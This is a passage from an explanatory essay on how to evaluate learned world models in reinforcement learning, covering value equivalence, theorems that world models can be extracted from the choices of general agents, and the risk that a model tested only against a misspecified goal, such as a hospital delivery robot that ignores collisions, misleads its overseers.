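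*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) studied two board games and three Atari games and also found that MuZero's model can become inaccurate over longer sequences. MuZero still played well because its planning corrected the errors. The model would pass a test of playing strength even though its long-range predictions would fail a test of accuracy.

### More goals leave fewer acceptable models

The two standards become more alike as the number of goals grows. Suppose the robot opens a drawer that is empty with probability 0.5, contains a pen with probability 0.4 and contains a key with probability 0.1. If the key is worth 10 and the other outcomes are worth nothing, a model that gives the key a probability of 0.1 gets the expected value right, however it divides the remaining 0.9 between "pen" and "empty".

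Suppose the robot may also receive a second goal, under which only the pen has value, and it is worth 5. The expected value is 2, so the model must give the pen a probability of 0.4. That leaves 0.5 for an empty drawer, so only the true model is acceptable. A third goal, under which the pen is worth 5 and the key 10, doesn't constrain the model further, because its expected value is the sum of the other two.

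Each combination of a policy and a value function gives one equation for every situation. In a world with 100 situations and four actions, a model has 4 × 100 × 99 = 39,600 probabilities that can vary freely, and one combination fixes at most 100 of them. Combining 99 suitable value functions with four policies that each always take a different action is enough to fix them all. Grimm and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that the number of constraints can grow in this way, with the number of policies times the number of value functions. If no policy ever takes a particular action, adding value functions does not constrain the model's predictions for that action.

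This convergence requires a model that can represent the truth. Grimm and colleagues point out that if the available models are too simple, none is value equivalent for every policy and every function. Whichever model is chosen will then be wrong about something, and someone has to decide which errors matter least. The argument from limited capacity therefore still applies, however many goals there are.

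In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require a model to predict only the values that policies actually have under one fixed reward. Many different models can meet this requirement, even if the test includes every policy. All of them lead to an optimal policy, but they can predict anything about features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of an image.

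To rule out such models, the reward has to vary too. For a policy π, let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one, r the list of rewards in each situation, and I the identity matrix. The values are

$$v = r + \gamma P v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\, r$$

If a model gives the right v for every possible r, its inverse matrix must be the true one, and so must its P. With only one r, many different choices of P can give the same v.

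### Reading a model off an agent's choices

If an agent can achieve many different goals, its behaviour should contain a lot of information about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models*, without assuming that the agent has an explicit predictive model. They assume that the world has finitely many situations, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the probability of an action leading from one situation to another is fixed. They also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.

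The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate and serves as the measure of regret.

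To see how choices reveal probabilities, imagine a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. A researcher gives a robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then get the door to open at most r times in 100 pulls, or raise its right arm and then get the door to open more than r times. The arm it raises shows which result it is aiming for.

At r = 29, "more than r" has a 54% chance of success, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. At r = 30, "at most r" has a 55% chance, so it raises its left arm. By repeating the question with different values of r, the researcher finds where the agent switches arms and infers that the lever works about 30% of the time, without the agent having to state a probability.

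A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. If it only has to reach half of the best possible chance, it could choose either arm for values of r from 28 to 31. But it must still raise its right arm for every value up to 27 and its left for every value from 32 up, so the estimate can't be far off.

For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

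When P is 0.3, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Failure rate δ | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.020 |

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent whose chance of success on very deep goals is only a tenth of the best possible reveals more about the world than a perfect agent with much shallower goals. For nearly perfect agents with deep goals, the error shrinks faster than this formula indicates, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

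The result does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If a goal must be met right after the first action, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will make the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 50% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices are not enough to estimate the transition probabilities, even roughly.

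The method was also tested in a simulated world with 20 situations and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The optimal policy for a single goal reveals much less about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer with no other information about the world learns from knowing which policy is optimal for one task. With 20 situations and five actions, the observer learns 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, whereas a complete description of that world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

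### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses them to plan. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and never chooses at random.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but for agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives,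 one for each order in which the successes and failures could occur.

As Cifuentes points out, the extension has the strange consequence that the theorem still applies even if every situation looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge of the world only for the first choice, when it must work out which alternative is more likely.

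Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true situation. It may also fail if the agent loses reward for taking longer. Most practical tasks have some time pressure, so it is uncertain how much an agent must reveal if it is only good at ordinary tasks.

Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If something happens with probability 0.001, the estimate extracted from a perfect agent with goals up to depth 101 could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use extracted models to check the safety of an agent's plans. But many accidents are rare, and an extracted model is least likely to be right about rare events.

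Also, no range of goals would reveal every fact about the world. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may need to know this if its environment changes, for instance because someone replaces part of the machine it controls.

### When the stated goal is wrong

Testing a model relative to a goal is risky if the goal omits something important. Suppose a hospital robot's stated goal is to deliver medicine as quickly as possible, and it can go through a busy hall or along a back corridor.

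| | Minutes through hall | Minutes through corridor | Chance of hitting someone in hall | Chance of hitting someone in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 5 | 2% | 0% |
| Model X | 4 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Model Y | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2% | 0% |

Under the stated goal, model X is perfect. It predicts both delivery times correctly, so the robot takes the faster route. With model Y, the robot takes the corridor and loses a minute. A tester who measures value error, regret or delivery time will choose model X.

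The hospital then realises that it should have counted collisions, and decides that each is as bad as a delay of 100 minutes. The hall's actual total is now 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6 minutes, and the corridor's is 5. But a robot with model X still takes the hall, because the model's predicted totals are 4 and 5 minutes. With model Y, the predicted totals are 7.2 and 4.9, and the robot takes the corridor. Correcting the goal therefore doesn't fix the error in model X, and a nurse who had asked earlier whether the hall route was safe would also have got a wrong answer from it.

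Training can easily produce a model like X. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that a model that only has to predict values under one reward can be wrong in any way about features that don't affect that reward. The stated goal doesn't count collisions, so training for it doesn't teach the model to predict them.

A goal-neutral measure doesn't necessarily help. If a tester averages the squared errors of each model's four forecasts, with times in minutes and collisions as probabilities, model X scores far better than model Y. Model X's only error adds 0.0004 to its total, while model Y's errors about time add 1.45. Using the log score for collisions would reveal model X's error, because a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty the first time a collision happens. The tester would still have to decide to score collisions separately, and would need data that include collisions.

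A tester can look for such gaps by checking the model against goals that nobody has given the agent, such as reaching the ward without touching anyone or keeping the noise down at night. Each goal that makes something new matter rules out more wrong models, as the pen did with the drawer. It helps if people who did not write the original goal propose the new ones, since they are less likely to overlook the same things.

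### Choosing a test for the use

If the goal is stable and well understood, and failures during testing do little harm, the most informative test is to use the model for that goal many times. Parker gives the example of forecasting the output of a particular set of wind turbines, where a tester can check whether the forecasts are nearly always accurate enough. A small model that ignores everything else may be the best choice for this task, because any capacity used for other things would be wasted.

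A developer who doesn't know what users will want has more reason to test accuracy broadly. The developer can report errors separately for each variable and kind of action, since combining them into a single total would hide how they were weighted. A hospital could then see that a model predicts travel times well but collisions badly, and a warehouse without people in it might reasonably use the same model anyway.

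Someone who oversees an agent needs the model to be tested on the questions they will ask, including questions about actions the agent will probably reject and outcomes its goal leaves out. The agent's success at its task provides little evidence of how well the model answers these questions. Parker's approach can accommodate this by treating oversight as a separate purpose with its own users. Model X would then be adequate for fast deliveries but not for deciding whether to allow the robot into the hall.
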